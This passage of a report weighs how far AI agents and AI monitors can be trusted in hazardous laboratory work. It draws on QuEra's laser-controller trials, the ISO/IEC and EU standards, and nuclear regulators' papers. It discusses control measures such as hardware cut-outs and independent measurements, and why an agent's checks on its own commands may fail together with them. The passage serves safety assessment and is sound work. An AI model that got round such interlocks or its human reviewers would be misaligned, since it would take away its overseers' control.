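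The misses were harmless. The controller reported each one correctly, and the laser was back on target before the next trial. QuEra traced all five to one condition of the test rig, not the program. Excluding them would leave 695 trials with no misses and lower the upper bound from 1.5% to about 0.4%. A safety analyst should normally include such misses, because a safety function depends on its hardware as well as its program. The common cause also makes the 1.5% bound less reliable, since the calculation treats the misses as independent.

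There is much less evidence that the controller reports failures correctly than that it can recover. It had only five misses to report, and it reported all five correctly. That leaves an upper bound of 45% on the chance that it would report a miss as a success.

The testbed stood in a working laboratory with people walking past, and the laser also jumped to a wrong frequency 43 times without anyone causing it. The controller recovered it every time. With so few faults, the upper bound on the controller's failure rate is still about 7%, but these faults represent ordinary conditions better because nobody chose them.

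QuEra's agent also tuned the laser to hold its frequency better. Before tuning, the laser lost its lock 1.6 times an hour. At that rate, it would probably have lost lock about 30 times in the 19-hour test that followed, but it never did. This is overwhelming evidence that the laser improved, but weak evidence that it would run unattended for a week. Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives about a 10% chance of that, though it doesn't account for anything else engineers know about the laser.

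### A fixed program or live decisions

QuEra (2026) describes the controller it tested in these trials as a conventional program, "not a model making decisions at runtime". Claude wrote the controller by experimenting on the testbed, but it contains no language model. Tuning still requires the agent to make decisions live.

Test results for a fixed program remain relevant until someone changes the program or the apparatus, whereas a live agent's results may lapse with the next update to its model. For example, the version of the program that recovered the laser in 695 of 700 trials is the same one that will run in the next experiment. Engineers can also read a fixed program and work out what it would do if a sensor failed.

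Adelard adds that if designers can compute the right decision for every input, they should use conventional software. Claude managed to write rules that capture most of the expert judgement that recovering the laser had seemed to need. Once such rules exist, designers have little reason to have the model decide each time.

However, calling a controller "inspectable" can make people too confident in it. Claude both wrote and validated the controller, so one misunderstanding could have affected the program and its tests. QuEra reduced this risk by having engineers review every step and decide what counted as success. More than once, a laser specialist stopped the agent from pursuing something that looked right but was wrong. Reviewers with less time or knowledge might have missed those errors, and a longer program would have been harder to review. Adelard singles out the use of generative AI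 to write and test software as a concern.

The tuning work had a better safeguard, a final measurement on an instrument the agent could not influence. The agent's settings matched a specialist's manual tune across most of the range. They also suppressed a source of noise that the specialist had missed because it did not appear on the instruments people normally watch during tuning. An independent measurement like this is useful whether a person or an agent did the work.

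The main drawback of a fixed program is that it handles only the situations its author considered. Four QuEra specialists had earlier spent two to three weeks writing a recovery script that covered only the faults they had listed. Claude's program covers hundreds of cases, but others will arise. A live agent might correctly diagnose a new fault or misread it, as Claude did with the foam at Genentech. When the apparatus is dangerous, the right response to an unfamiliar fault is usually to put the apparatus in a safe state and call someone. A fixed program can do that if it detects that the fault matches none of its known cases.

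When a wrong decision could cause serious harm, it is therefore safer for an agent to write a program than to make decisions live, as long as people review the program and test it with independent instruments. Live decisions are easier to defend when every permitted choice is harmless. QuEra's tuning came close to meeting this condition because the system reversed any setting that lost the lock.

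### What official bodies accept

*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control, and AI used to design safety functions. An agent behind a hardware interlock falls into the second category, and an agent that wrote the interlock's program would fall into the third. The technical report describes methods and risks but sets no requirements.

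ISO/IEC is preparing a successor, the TS 22440 series, as a technical specification, a type of document that can set requirements. The series keeps the old title, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. The comment period for its third part, which gives examples of application, closed on 11 April 2026. According to BSI, the British standards body, the series also keeps the original scope, including the use of conventional technology to protect a system that contains AI.

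In a 2024 paper, the nuclear regulators CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC wrote that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component, and that testing alone cannot give significant assurance for most AI systems. Safety may therefore have to come from the rest of the system, such as conventional equipment that limits what the AI can do. The regulators also favour the simplest technology that works, but they accept AI where its failure would be tolerable. For instance, the risk that AI-controlled equipment in a sealed glove box damages the box may be negligible compared with the radiation dose the equipment spares a worker. The paper is neither a requirement nor formal guidance.

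British safety specialists still had these doubts in 2026, but they looked harder for ways to address them. Adelard concludes that an AI component cannot currently match the reliability of conventional software. It suggests that a plant might still justify using one if the plant can tolerate the AI's failures, if other equipment prevents them from causing harm, or if the AI removes more risk than it adds. A plant that relies on tolerating failures must also show that the AI is worth having, because fixed limits that make every possible output safe would make a random number generator safe too.

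Adelard is most cautious about agents that plan long sequences of actions. It expects their use to be limited to situations where every possible behaviour of the system can be shown to be safe, such as a robot in an enclosed space. That would exclude most dangerous experiments unless hardware limits removed the danger first.

ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (April 2026) reports that research has found no suitable way to assure AI where failure would have significant consequences. It also reports signs that a suitable overall design may allow an adequate safety case in some applications. The project examined two uses of image analysis, not agents, and found no fundamental reason either would be incompatible with British nuclear regulation. ONR states that these findings are not a formal regulatory position.

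The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, allows machine learning in safety functions but requires an outside body to assess safety components that use it and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". A fixed program that an agent wrote would probably fall outside this category, because it does not evolve. A trained model that no longer learns is harder to classify. An outside assessor would still need a way to judge the model's reliability, and the nuclear regulators could not find one.

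### Whether AI should receive any credit

None of these bodies provides a failure rate for AI that an analyst could use in a calculation. The 2024 paper comes close to giving AI no credit, since it says that without such a figure it is hard to trust a component "with any level of integrity".

Supporters of zero credit also argue that credit matters most when a laboratory uses it to justify a weaker control elsewhere. Suppose a laboratory has a cut-out that fails once in 100 demands, and adds an AI monitor that watches the vessel through a camera. If the analyst credits the monitor with failing one time in ten, the combination appears to fail once in 1,000 demands. But if steam hides the vessel whenever it overheats, the monitor adds no protection and the true figure is still one in 100. If the laboratory had instead bought a cut-out that fails once in 1,000 demands and installed the monitor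 without credit, it would still have the one in 1,000 failure rate it was relying on.

The opposing view is that assigning a monitor zero credit for reducing risk is also an estimate, and one that is too low if the monitor catches most faults. British guidance lets analysts assume that a person will respond correctly to an alarm nine times in ten, although nobody can inspect the person's reasoning. About 30 trials without a failure would support the same figure for an AI monitor. IEC 61511, a related standard for chemical and similar plants, provides a precedent. It lets analysts claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk for an ordinary control system that does not meet the safety standard. A laboratory that can claim no credit also has less reason to pay for a monitor that might save someone's life.

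ONR advises operators to start with stricter controls when they are unsure how reliable an AI component is, and allows them to relax some controls if experience shows they are unnecessary. This offers some support for earning trust gradually. But a period without incidents is poor evidence that a monitor for rare accidents works, because the monitor may never have had to act. Staging faults to see whether the monitor responds would provide better evidence.

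The disagreement depends largely on whether 30 trials can represent the next real demand. They might if the model's only task is to spot liquid under a vessel. Staff could test it by spilling water in different places, in different light and with steam in the air, and then keep using the same version. ONR found that a narrow model trained for one task can be easier to validate than a generative model with many uses. An agent that plans new experiments keeps meeting new situations, so 30 past successes are much weaker evidence about the next one. Operators also meet new situations, but industry has decades of experience with how people respond to alarms and very little with how agents do.

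It therefore seems defensible to credit a narrow, fixed monitor with a tenfold reduction in risk if it has its own sensor and has passed realistic tests. A general agent should receive no credit for catching its own dangerous commands, however good its record, because the misunderstanding behind a bad command is likely to affect the check too. Installing a hardware cut-out would usually cost less than gathering the evidence needed to show that the agent's checks deserve credit.
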